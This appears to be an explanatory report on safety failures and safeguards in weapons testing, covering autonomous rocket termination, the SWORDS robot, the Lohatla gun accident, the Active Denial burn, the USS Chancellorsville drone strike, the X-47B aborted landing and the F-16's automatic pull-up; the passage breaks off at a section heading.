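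Ground equipment is also expensive and easily disrupted by bad weather or by animals that dig and chew near the radars. With an autonomous system, the Space Force could do without about a dozen facilities for each launch at Cape Canaveral, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* (2022). Such a system can also permit routes on which the rocket's exhaust would block a command from the ground. It might have saved Bluegill, since a missile with two good tracking sources aboard can still be tracked when an island radar stops following it.

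These arguments come largely from people who want the change. Agte and colleagues work in or with naval missile testing, and they give no overall figure for the savings or the rate of wrong terminations. They admit that autonomy moves much of the difficulty from the range to checking the equipment and its rules beforehand.

Software also brings a new common-cause failure. If both computers run the same program, one mistake in it can make both fail, however far apart they are on the rocket. The Range Commanders Council allows no credible failure of this kind, but nobody can show that a system meets this requirement by counting successful flights, for the same reason that nobody runs 2,995 trials. An officer with a separate radar and transmitter is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

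A faster decision also does not help if the rest of the system is slow. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the autonomous system set off its charges, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later. The delay would have been the same if an officer had sent the command. SpaceX redesigned the system.

The hardest cases are those the rule-writers did not foresee. In January 2018 a European Ariane 5 rocket left French Guiana on the wrong heading and passed close to the town of Kourou. By the time the range staff understood this, they reportedly judged that debris from destroying the rocket would endanger the town more than letting it fly on. The rocket put its two satellites into orbit, but not the intended one. A computer with a simple rule to destroy any rocket that crossed a set line might have destroyed this one. Analysts could write a rule that also accounted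 for where the debris would fall, but they would have to think of it before the launch.

The loss from removing the officer depends on how often a person has useful information that the rules leave out and enough time to act on it. This is probably rare for a rocket that has flown many times on a familiar route, because the officer would mostly apply the same written limits more slowly. Prototype weapons are a harder case because their designers know less about how they fail, and a ship may enter the danger area after the range has approved the rules.

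The council lets an autonomous system supplement the ground command, but permits it to replace that command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Range staff at Vandenberg still have displays to watch on launch day. But keeping the officer's command as a backup requires transmitters, a radio link and people to run them, which the Space Force wants to stop paying for in 2030.

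## Ground weapons that moved or fired wrongly: the SWORDS robot, the Lohatla gun and the Active Denial beam

A missile range can keep people kilometres from the launch, but crews and volunteers often work within metres of a ground weapon. If its barrel turns the wrong way, it may point at them before a safety officer can react.

### A remote-controlled robot with a machine gun

SWORDS was a 125-pound (57-kilogram) tracked robot. It carried a light machine gun and 350 rounds, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007). Published versions of its full name differ, but one is Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System. The American company Foster-Miller built it from its Talon bomb-disposal robot. In early 2005 the US Army was preparing to send 18 to Iraq that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three went, and not until summer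 2007.

A soldier operated the SWORDS robot and its gun from a terminal. The gun could fire only on that soldier's order, and the robot had no software for choosing targets. This arrangement was a sound safeguard against the robot firing by itself, but it could not stop the tracks or the gun mount from moving. Such movement could endanger friendly troops by pointing a loaded gun at them, even if nobody had pressed the trigger.

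The SWORDS robot sometimes moved without an order. Foster-Miller's spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, described three such cases to *Wired*'s defence blog, Danger Room, for its article *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*. She said all three happened before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006.

- A wire came loose. The company then put redundant wiring on every circuit, so that a second wire could carry the signal if the first failed.
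- A soldered connection broke. The company responded by double-soldering everything.
- During a test, engineers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. When the motor began to overheat, the robot switched it off and slid back down the hill.

Loose wires and bad solder are ordinary faults, but on the slope the robot seems to have worked as its designers intended. A scripted failsafe switched off the hot motor to protect it, which let an armed vehicle slide downhill. The designers may have been thinking of level ground.

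### How a moving gun became a robot rebellion

In April 2008, at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh, someone asked what had become of SWORDS. Kevin Fahey, the official in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes, answered that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", but said it had never fired when it was not supposed to. *Popular Mechanics* published the remark on 9 April. Its writer added that the Army had quickly pulled the robot off the battlefield and that it had "swung around in the wrong direction", which was the writer's interpretation, not Fahey's words.

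Two days later, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* turned this into a joke about robots trying to aim at American soldiers. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq, Army Pulls Plug* suggested that the gun had pointed at friendly troops. Neither had evidence beyond Fahey's sentence. By 7 May, Iraqi insurgents were claiming that their engineers had reprogrammed the robots and turned them on the Americans. The Jamestown Foundation's *Iraqi Mujahideen Claim to Have Decoded U.S. Military Robots* found this unlikely, because there were no reports of insurgents capturing or even meeting any of the three robots. In 2023 another official's conference remark similarly became a false story about an AI drone that attacked its operator.

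The corrections came within a week of the first article. Fahey told Danger Room by email that SWORDS was still deployed, and Black called the story "an urban legend". Gizmodo then ran its own correction, *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. These statements refute the story of a robot rebellion. The Army had not withdrawn the robots from Iraq, and both Fahey and the company said the gun could not fire, or had not fired, without an order. But "urban legend" was too strong, since Black went on to describe three uncommanded movements.

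The robots were also not doing the job the Army had bought them for. The journalist Stew Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that they sat in fixed positions behind sandbags. A Foster-Miller executive, Robert Quinn, told him that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about sending them on combat missions. If the robot could not move, Quinn asked, why not just put the gun on a tripod? Fahey said at the conference that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed an urgent request from the field, which had rushed the robot through development without thorough engineering. By "everybody" he may have meant to include the soldiers who operated it, but Quinn attributed the doubts to senior Army leaders.

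Almost a decade later, Magnuson recalled in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the robot's chassis had moved without a command at a demonstration for Army leaders shortly before deployment. This does not fit easily with Black's account, which put all three movements before the 2006 certification, because the robots did not go to Iraq until 2007. Either the demonstration took place earlier than Magnuson's wording suggests, or there was a fourth movement that the company did not mention. *Popular Mechanics* looked into the matter again and complained that the company had still not explained the robot's "technical issues", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*. The Army had authorized 80 more robots but never found the money for them.

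In an older anecdote, a prototype of the Sergeant York, an American radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, aimed at a reviewing stand full of officers during a 1982 demonstration. No test report or first-hand account from the time has turned up to confirm it, so it can't be used as evidence of what the gun did or why.

### Nine deaths at Lohatla

The accident at Lohatla, an army training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape, happened during a live-fire exercise, not a weapons test. On 12 October 2007 an air-defence battery lined up eight 35-millimetre guns 20 metres apart, all facing the same way, to fire at ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament the official account (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Each gun had two barrels and a crew of four. This was the battery's first day with live ammunition, but two days earlier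 another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of the eight guns without trouble.

The mount of this gun can turn through a full circle, so something has to keep the barrels pointing down the range. There were three possible limits:

- In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrels so that they can't move from side to side.
- In electric mode, the barrels are free to move, but a computer keeps them within boundaries that someone has entered beforehand.
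- Mechanical end-stops can block the mount at each edge of the permitted arc. They also disconnect its electrical and hydraulic systems, according to Richard Young, the head of a South African defence electronics company, whom Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, interviewed.

All eight guns were in manual mode that day, so their crews relied on the clamps and any end-stops in place.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the far right jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other seven kept firing, which Lekota described as normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired a burst along the line, where the other seven crews were standing. The shells killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

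Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota's published text gives 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, while *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), a news agency report of the same speech in the Mail & Guardian, gives an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, so one barrel would need 1.5 to 2.1 seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds and about 0.8 seconds to fire eight. The figures were probably mixed up in the retelling. In every account the burst lasted about two seconds or less, which gave the safety officer almost no chance to stop it.

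An early newspaper report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), gave a much more dramatic account, in which the gun spun through a full circle and sprayed hundreds of shells. In this account, an officer tried to shut it down but failed because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Jim O'Halloran, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, doubted that software caused the accident. He suggested that a jammed shell had set off the ammunition and spun the turret, and said it was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). Young suspected the software. He told ITWeb that during trials of upgraded guns in the 1990s he had seen one go out of control several times and knock down the steel poles that the testers had put up to restrain it.

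The army's board of inquiry reported in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical. Lekota told reporters that the link between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox on gun 124 had broken (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). The gearbox turns the gun from side to side, and the lever apparently switches it between hand and motor drive. If the link broke, the motor might still be able to turn the gun with the lever set to hand drive, but in his summary Lekota did not explain the sequence or why the clamp failed to hold.

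Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. Apparently nobody had noticed the damage before, and crews had been firing at least some of those ten guns. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to correct it or what maintenance the pins needed.

The police agreed with the board that neither software nor negligence was to blame. Young disputed both findings on negligence because his information suggested that the end-stops were not in place. He and the board could both be right about the mechanics, since a broken pin could have started the swing and a missing stop could have let it continue. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, later asked in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* why the gun's static safety pins, which also limit its arc, had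 not held. By then there was a new defence minister, and the army had still not released the board's report. The published findings explain what broke but not why nothing else stopped the barrel, which makes the finding of no negligence hard to accept as it stands.

The army suspended all firing of its 35-millimetre guns until it knew the cause, according to a ministerial reply in parliament recorded by People's Assembly. The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before anyone trained on them again, and training without live ammunition. It also wanted a redesign to make them safer to handle, followed by a new operational test before the army accepted them back. The guns stayed in service, since Army Technology reported a later order for spare parts, but it is unclear how much of the redesign took place.

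### An airman burned by a heat beam

The Active Denial System is an American weapon that drives people away by heating their skin with a 95-gigahertz beam of millimetre waves, which are very short radio waves. Kenny, Ziskin and colleagues (2008), in *A Narrative Summary and Independent Assessment of the Active Denial System*, reviewed its safety for the Pentagon office responsible for non-lethal weapons. The beam penetrates only about 0.4 millimetres into the skin. People pull away when their skin reaches roughly 44 °C, while first-degree burns begin at about 51 °C and second-degree burns, which often blister, at about 58 °C.

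The operator of the Humvee-mounted version sits in the passenger seat and watches the target through cameras. A laser rangefinder measures the distance. The operator chooses one of four power levels, from 25 to 100 percent, and a time from one to six seconds, then aims with a joystick and pulls the trigger. At any distance, full power for six seconds delivers 24 times as much energy as 25 percent power for one second.

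The right setting depends on the distance, because the beam's strength varies along its length and peaks at a range called the *Fresnel maximum*. In 2001, researchers found that the first version was too powerful there, and they refocused its antenna. The beam still had a peak, so the operator had to use less power and a shorter exposure on anyone standing near that range.

The beam's real strengths are secret, but made-up numbers show the danger. Suppose skin starts at 34 °C and the beam, at some distance from its peak, warms it by 10 degrees a second. Even if the person stands still, the skin reaches 44 °C after one second and 54 °C at the end of a two-second shot, which is below the threshold for a second-degree burn. If the beam is twice as strong at its peak, skin there passes 44 °C after half a second and 58 °C after 1.2 seconds, so the person has 0.7 seconds to get clear. The skin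 of someone who failed to move would reach 74 °C by the end of the shot. Real skin warms less steadily because some heat spreads into the tissue below.

Reflections complicate the choice further. When researchers bounced the beam off the ground, volunteers' peak skin temperature rose by 10.9 degrees, compared with 7.4 degrees for a direct shot. The volunteers also moved away sooner, and the researchers concluded that this kept the margin of safety about the same. The margin holds only if the person is free to move and does so promptly.

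On 4 April 2007, at Moody Air Force Base in Georgia, the Active Denial beam gave a volunteer airman second-degree burns on his legs, covering about 8 percent of his body. He was standing at or near the Fresnel maximum, and the operator had used the wrong power and time settings for that distance. A burn centre treated him for two days, and he chose to return to duty within two weeks, though some redness remained.

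Specialists repeated the exposure on target boards and found that those settings would predictably cause blisters. This is good evidence that ordinary heating caused the injury, rather than some unknown effect of the waves. Air Force investigators also found that people had not properly followed the procedures in the weapon's training and safety plans.

Field demonstrations of the same vehicle in 2005 and 2006 had caused only a few small blisters that needed no treatment. At Moody, a security unit was training with the weapon while evaluating it. The Pentagon hoped to field it by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A trial by a weapon's future users is more realistic, but it depends more on people who are still learning which settings are dangerous.

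It is unclear whether the Air Force suspended testing after the accident. Kenny and colleagues describe the investigation and the changes that followed but do not mention a halt. The changes were more emphasis on training, clearer procedures and improved software. The next version, then under construction, was also due to have software with more levels of safety. Kenny and colleagues do not specify any new limit on power or time, so it is impossible to tell whether the software blocked a dangerous setting or only warned the operator.

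The panel judged these improvements adequate and the weapon unlikely to injure people. Its members were outside experts, but the non-lethal weapons office paid for the review, and specialists who had supported the investigation briefed them on the accident. The beam's strength is also secret, so other researchers cannot check how wide the margin of safety is.

### Which safeguards could have caught the faults

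Foster-Miller's extra wires made a single break in SWORDS less likely to matter, but they did not determine what the motors would do if both wires failed. A separate monitor could have cut the power whenever the robot's movements did not match its orders. That would not have helped on the slope, where the robot slid when its motor lost power. There, the robot needed a brake held open by electric current, with a spring to clamp it shut when the current stopped. Such brakes are common on lifts and cranes, although Gizmodo's correction suggested that nobody could have done much about the slide.

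The best chance to find the broken pins at Lohatla was an inspection before the exercise, and the army would have had more reason to do one if the manufacturer had told it about the failure abroad. The technicians could also have tested the repaired gun unloaded, with the neighbouring crews out of the way, which might have revealed the fault unless the link broke only when firing resumed. End-stops strong enough to hold the mount would have worked without anyone knowing about the pins. A switch at each stop that also cut the firing circuit would have kept the gun from shooting even if the mount broke through. Both are engineered safeguards, which rank above any drill the crew had to remember.

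The vehicle at Moody already had a laser rangefinder, and its controls held the power and time settings. An interlock could have checked those settings against the distance and blocked the shot. The volunteer's safety would still have depended on a correct distance reading, and the rangefinder could give a false one if its laser was aimed at the wrong person or at a wall behind him. For training, the Air Force could instead have capped every shot at a level that was safe at the Fresnel maximum. The beam might then have been too weak to drive anyone away at longer range, but the volunteer's safety would not have depended on the rangefinder or the operator's choice of setting.

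## USS Chancellorsville, 2013: a target drone that did not turn away

On 16 November 2013, off Point Mugu in California, a target drone endangered the crew of USS Chancellorsville, whereas the danger at Lohatla and Moody came from the weapon that people were firing.

The cruiser USS *Chancellorsville*, since renamed *Robert Smalls*, was testing new software for Aegis, the system that connects its radar, computers and weapons. *Revenge of the Drones* (Cenciotti, 2013) reports that the ship was going through its Combat System Ship Qualification Trials. In that day's exercise, the crew was to track drones on radar without shooting at them.

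The drone was a BQM-74E, a bright orange jet about 13 feet (4 metres) long that weighed 455 pounds (206 kilograms) and could reach 515 knots at sea level. A team at Point Mugu steered it by radio. To imitate an anti-ship missile, the team flew it straight at the cruiser, intending to turn it away before it arrived, but it did not turn.

The Navy's investigation report is dated 28 March 2014, and USNI News published it that summer. The times given to the second below come from passages quoted in *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a post on Navy Matters, a blog that is often scathing about the Navy. The entry for 13:13:46 is calculated from an assumed speed of 500 knots.

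| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier that day | The drone control system fails or behaves abnormally several times |
| About 13:13:46 | The drone is two nautical miles from the ship |
| Before impact | The team orders a turn, and the drone flies on. An alert on the ship recommends firing, but nobody gives the order |
| 13:14:00 | The drone hits the ship |
| 13:14:17 | The test conductor calls "Rogue Drone" |
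| By 13:27 | The crew has put out the fire |

Cenciotti's early report put the impact at 1.25, which is closer to the time the fire went out.

The drone carried no warhead, but it punched a 3-foot hole in the port side, crossed the main computer room and stopped against the far wall, spraying jet fuel. David Gentry, a sailor in the room, suffered second-degree burns to his hand and arm, and a second sailor had minor burns. Navy Times reported that Gentry got five contractors out and then joined a hose team. The first water started new electrical fires because the room still had power. Repairs took about six months and cost about $30 million.

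### The control link and the parachute

The team controlled the drone with the System for Naval Target Control, a network of consoles, ground radios and transponders. Investigators found that an incorrect configuration had greatly increased message traffic on this network and made it unstable. The system also used a crowded radio band, where interference can make a drone hard to control.

NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports the findings of Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet. Harris wrote that the team knew about the day's earlier failures, launched the drone anyway and did not tell the ship. The station's statement that the system "ignored" the command to turn describes a fault rather than disobedience, because the drone had no goal of its own.

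Radioing the captain about the earlier failures would have taken almost no effort. He could then have refused the run, asked for the drone to turn away farther from the ship, or told his officers to be ready to shoot it down.

Target drones commonly have a preset failsafe for a lost control link. *MIL-T-18232B(AS)*, an older American specification, calls for a parachute that the controller can release at any time, with the engine stopping as it opens. The parachute must also open automatically a set time after the drone loses the radio carrier signal that conveys its commands.

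Even if the BQM-74E followed the same rule, the parachute might not have helped. An unstable control system can keep transmitting a carrier without getting the right commands through, and the drone's receiver would then not detect a lost link. If the carrier did disappear, the drone could still have reached the ship before the set time ran out. Another Navy target, the AQM-37C, goes into a spiral dive only after 30 seconds off course. A drone at 500 knots covers more than four nautical miles in that time.

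The controller's parachute command is a simple form of flight termination. But if it went through the same unstable system as the turn command, one fault could have blocked both commands.

### A warning call with 14 seconds to spare

A warning call asks one person to notice a danger and tell another person, who then has to act. Each step takes time, and the speed of the drone determines how much there is. A knot is one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, an hour, so 500 knots is

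500 × 1,852 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 257 metres a second.

From two nautical miles away, the drone reaches the ship in

2 × 1,852 ÷ 257 ≈ 14.4 seconds.

Suppose the drone should turn at that distance. The test conductor, who runs the exercise from the range, takes five seconds to be sure that it has not turned and three more to make the call. An officer on the ship then takes four seconds to order the gun to fire. These times are invented but not slow, and they add up to 12 seconds. By then the drone is about 600 metres away and will hit in 2.4 seconds. If the drone should have turned at four nautical miles, the same 12 seconds would leave almost 17 more before impact, with the drone more than four kilometres away. Moving the turning point outwards is therefore an easy way to make a warning call more useful.

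The actual "rogue drone" call came 17 seconds after the impact. To reach the ship while the drone was still two nautical miles out, it would have had to come about 31 seconds earlier. According to the report, the test conductor made this call, although NBC 7 San Diego blamed the ship's crew for not raising the alert. A reader of the blog, citing the report, wrote that officers in the ship's combat information centre, where they direct its weapons, were waiting to hear the call from Point Mugu.

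If the crew heard no warning, the drone might have turned safely, or the person responsible for the warning might not yet have noticed that it hadn't. The exercise script made this uncertainty worse because it gave the crew no procedure for checking whether a drone was still coming after the point where it should have turned.

The rule could have been reversed, so that the crew would treat the drone as rogue and shoot it unless the controllers had confirmed each turn by radio before the drone reached an agreed distance. If a radio broke or a controller was slow, the Navy would then lose only a drone, provided the range had kept other ships and aircraft out of the line of fire. Test organisations say they accept such losses. The U.S. Air Force's *ACCMAN11-2BQM-167AV3* (2025), a manual for crews who fly a different target drone, calls the drones expendable and says no mission is important enough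 to risk a life.

### Why nobody fired the ship's gun

The cruiser could also defend itself without help from the range. It carried the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar that serves as a last defence against missiles. On 16 November the gun's operator received a "recommend fire" alert on his console. He announced it aloud in the combat information centre but did not repeat it over the internal voice network. Only the captain, the tactical action officer and the air warfare coordinator could authorize firing, and the coordinator heard the operator but did not act.

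The script can explain part of this, since it contained no steps for firing the Phalanx at a drone. The officers had prepared for a tracking exercise and would have had only a few seconds to rethink what was happening.

The crew had also learned from earlier runs to distrust the display. When previous drones turned away, their tracks had "coasted", appearing to continue towards the ship. A tracking computer estimates an object's next position from its last known speed and course. If it loses contact, it may keep displaying the estimated position for a while in case the object reappears there. A drone that turns sharply can therefore leave behind a symbol that keeps approaching. On 16 November the symbol showed a drone that really was approaching, but the crew had seen similar symbols turn out to be harmless.

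Navy Matters took the coasting as evidence of a serious defect in Aegis. A retired systems engineer, who had worked on other tracking systems but not on Aegis, disagreed in the comments. He argued that designers tune a tracker to the movements they expect, and that attacking missiles do not usually reverse course at the last moment. If the tracker were retuned for drones, crews would train on a system that behaved differently in war. His explanation seems more likely than a general delay in the radar, though it leaves the crew with the same problem. Navy Matters suggested displaying a lost contact as a growing circle instead of a moving point, which would at least have shown the crew that the position was a guess.

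Many sailors also believed that shooting a BQM-74 within two nautical miles would shower their own ship with fragments. The Phalanx is a short-range gun, so crews who believed this had little or no range at which they would feel safe firing it. The investigators did not say whether the belief was right but recommended analysis and computer modelling to find out, which suggests that crews had been relying on a rule of thumb.

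### The death aboard the frigate Antrim

The fear of fragments had some basis. On 10 February 1983, the frigate USS *Antrim* was testing and training with its weapons off the American east coast when a target drone skipped off the sea and hit it. The drone started a fire in the wardroom and electronics spaces and killed a civilian instructor, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Antrim II (FFG-20)*. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *USS Antrim* reports that he was asleep in his bunk.

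Military Wiki's *USS Antrim (FFG-20)*, a weaker source than the Navy's short history, reports that the frigate's Phalanx hit the drone at close range and that the debris bounced off the water into the ship, where leftover fuel caught fire. The Navy's history does not mention gunfire.

That is physically plausible, because shells can wreck a drone without stopping it. A drone hit 15 metres above the sea takes about 1.7 seconds to fall. At 257 metres a second, it would travel roughly another 450 metres before touching the water, and it might then skip. Air resistance would shorten the distance, especially for small pieces, but wreckage from a drone hit a few hundred metres away could still reach the ship.

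So firing might not have saved the *Chancellorsville*, but it was still the better choice once the drone had failed to turn. An early hit might have dropped the drone in the sea, while holding fire let it hit the ship intact, at full speed and with its remaining fuel. The difference in deaths between the two accidents is weak evidence about whether to shoot, because it depended largely on who happened to be in the compartments that burned.

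### False confidence and the discipline that followed

Harris found that nearly everyone in the exercise thought a drone was extremely unlikely to hit the ship. They focused on targeting and data instead of safety, and this "false confidence in the system" made them slower to recognise and respond to the problem. Gentry, the burned sailor, later called the strike a million-to-one chance. The *Antrim* accident was a reason to doubt such odds, and the control system's failures that day were a much stronger one.

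The same confidence weakened safeguards that looked separate, making this a common-cause failure in people's expectations. It allowed the controllers to launch with a faulty system, and it gave the ship's officers a reason to discount the alert and the approaching track. The gun was not really an independent backup, because those officers were also waiting for the range's call.

Harris thought both groups had missed chances to prevent the accident. He questioned whether the control team could continue to serve Pacific Fleet ships adequately. The Navy took administrative action against the ship's captain, Andrew Hesser, and three of his crew: the tactical action officer, the air warfare coordinator and the combat system coordinator. According to Claims Journal, a Navy spokesman would not describe the penalties, citing privacy laws, but said Hesser had completed his tour without losing his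 command.

Harris argued against Hesser that Navy regulations make a captain responsible for the safety of his ship, whatever the range does. The rule is sound because a captain who assumes that someone else will stop the drone may not stop it himself. But the controllers had the earliest and easiest chance to prevent the accident. They could have kept the drone on the ground until they understood the failures, and they would have had more than 14 seconds to decide.

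The recommended study of fragments dealt with one reason for not shooting. The report also calls the rule on who could authorize firing the ship's standard procedure "at the time", so the ship may have changed it later. According to NAVAIR's *System for Naval Targets Control*, the Navy has since replaced the BQM-74 with the BQM-177A, which it controls through the system of that name. In a recent demonstration at Point Mugu, AI software flew a BQM-177A without a remote operator, the Department of War reported.

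### Taking the crew out of the drone's path

The Navy could already run the most dangerous trials with nobody aboard, using its Self-Defense Test Ship, a remotely controlled vessel that carries real radars and weapons from larger warships. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E (2015), called an uncrewed ship essential because safety concerns rule out most close-in engagements on crewed ones. In a later report on destroyers, covered by Defense Daily, the office explained that at close range, targets and the debris from intercepts put people at unacceptable risk.

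The tracking exercise brought the target drone as close to the ship as an intercept test would have, and the main protection was a radio command for the drone to turn. The exercise may have seemed safe enough for a ship that normally has a crew of about 330 because it involved no intercepts.

For tracking exercises with a crew aboard, the controllers could aim the drone to pass a mile or two to one side of the ship. A drone that ignored the command to turn away would then fly straight past, even if nobody noticed the failure in time. The practice would be less realistic, because a real missile would be coming at the crew, and a drone that veered off course could still hit the ship.

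## The X-47B's abandoned carrier landing and the F-16's automatic pull-up

The drone that hit the *Chancellorsville* flew on after its controllers ordered it to turn. Four months earlier, the X-47B, a much larger Navy drone, had turned away from an aircraft carrier without an order, as it was designed to do. The F-16 fighter has a system that takes control from the pilot for a few seconds. In both the X-47B and the F-16, a rule that engineers wrote in advance overrides the aircraft's current instructions.

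### A fault four miles behind the ship

Northrop Grumman built the X-47B, an experimental jet, to show that an unmanned aircraft could operate from a carrier. On 10 July 2013 it landed on USS *George H.W. Bush* off Virginia, took off and landed again. Defense Media Network reports that its hook caught the ship's third arresting wire on the first landing and the second wire on the next.

On its third approach, the X-47B was about four miles from the ship, with its wheels and hook down, when one of its three navigation computers failed. Rear Admiral Mat Winter explained in Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) that the computers constantly checked each other for faults. When two of them detected that the third had failed, the aircraft broke off the landing and climbed away, which naval aviators call a wave-off. It then flew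 clear of the ship until its operator gave it new instructions.

Engineers fit three computers so that the software can identify a faulty one when it disagrees with the others. If one computer puts the aircraft 120 metres above the sea and another puts it at 150, there is no way to tell which is wrong. If a third gives 121 metres, the software can discard the 150 and carry on with the other two. Engineers call this voting. It does not protect against a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in software that all three share.

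After the fault, the X-47B still had two working computers and could fly normally. But if those two had given different results, the aircraft would have had no majority to rely on. That risk was tolerable over open water but a poor one to take a few metres above a deck with people on it, so it made sense to end the approach at the first failure.

News reports differed over who aborted the landing. The Aviationist (2013) reported that the drone waved off without human intervention, while *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) reported that someone told it to abort. Winter's account suggests that the reports treated two decisions as one. The software ended the approach, and the flight testers then called off the third landing as a precaution. The operator sent the aircraft to NASA's airfield at Wallops Island, which was closer than its home base.

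The operator aboard the carrier used a computer, not a control stick, to give the aircraft instructions such as where to go next, and its software flew it. The landing signal officer, who watches approaches from beside the flight deck, could also order a wave-off with a hand-held switch linked to the drone. Once the drone was on deck, a crew member steered it with a controller worn on the arm.

An aircraft that abandons a landing needs somewhere else to go and enough fuel to get there, unlike the Minuteman III that could stay in its silo after shutting itself down in 2021. Planners therefore have to choose alternative airfields before the flight. The X-47B's diversion was the first time the Navy had operated it from an alternative airfield, according to NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, which attributes the diversion to a minor error. Five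 days later, a second X-47B set out for the carrier and turned back with an instrumentation problem. The programme therefore missed its goal of three carrier landings, as FlightGlobal reported, but this was a minor setback compared with the risk of bringing an aircraft with a known fault to the deck.

### How the F-16 predicts its own escape

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Others lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. The US Air Force calls such a crash controlled flight into terrain. As the service prepared to buy a newly developed automatic pull-up system, Air Force Materiel Command reported that these crashes had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979. They make up 26 percent of F-16 losses but 75 percent of pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's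 *Auto GCAS*.

Cockpit warnings had not solved the problem, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the escape maneuver itself. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of slides by the NASA manager of the tests, gives more detail.

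1. The navigation system places the aircraft over a digital map of ground heights.
2. The software scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach and keeps the highest point at each distance, which turns the landscape into a simple profile.
3. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull (which presses the pilot into the seat with five times his normal weight) and a climb.
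4. It compares that path with the profile, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.
5. If the path would no longer clear the ground with that allowance, the autopilot flies the recovery. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

The third step allows the system to wait so long. A pilot diving at a target is always heading for the ground, which is fine as long as he can still pull out, so the software has to check whether he can.

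A simplified example shows how much height an escape takes. Suppose an F-16 is descending at 50 metres a second over flat ground. The recovery takes one second to have any effect, and then the aircraft accelerates upwards at 20 metres per second squared. The height lost is the descent rate times the delay, plus the square of the descent rate divided by twice the acceleration:

50 × 1 + 50² ÷ (2 × 20) = 50 + 62.5 = 112.5 metres.

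At 100 metres a second, the same recovery takes 100 + 250 = 350 metres. Doubling the descent rate has more than tripled the height lost. No single trigger height suits both dives, because a trigger at 112.5 metres would be far too late for the faster aircraft, and one at 350 metres would interrupt the slower aircraft almost five seconds before it had to pull up.

### Why preventing the crash comes third

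Pilots objected to exactly that kind of interruption. A needless pull-up, which they call a nuisance activation, could spoil an attack or break up a close formation. The designers responded by ranking their aims, and Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out what each one requires:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
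- **Do not impede.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fights or drops weapons.
- **Avoid collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

The crash-prevention system puts preventing crashes last. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the introduction to an open-source version for other aircraft, explains why. If the software cannot confirm that its sensors are right, it does nothing, because it might otherwise fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. If it keeps interfering, pilots will switch it off and lose the protection.

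The designers still had to find out how early an automatic pull-up could begin before pilots objected to it. In a 1997 test programme with Sweden, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they were no longer comfortable waiting. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still avoid the ground.

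An aircraft descending at 50 metres a second loses 75 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. The recovery in the example should therefore begin between 187.5 and 112.5 metres above the ground. All errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction have to fit within those 75 metres. Otherwise, the engineers must accept either nuisance activations or a risk of hitting the ground.

The 1.5-second limit seems to have earned pilots' trust. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. The pilots also liked two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as an automatic recovery approaches. The sample was small, and Skoog was one of the researchers, but ordinary pilots seem to have reacted similarly. Skoog told AOPA, an American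 pilots' association, that their opinion reversed completely within weeks of the system entering service. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might come to rely on the system too much and use the arrows to fly closer to the ground.

### Who can overrule the automatic pull-up

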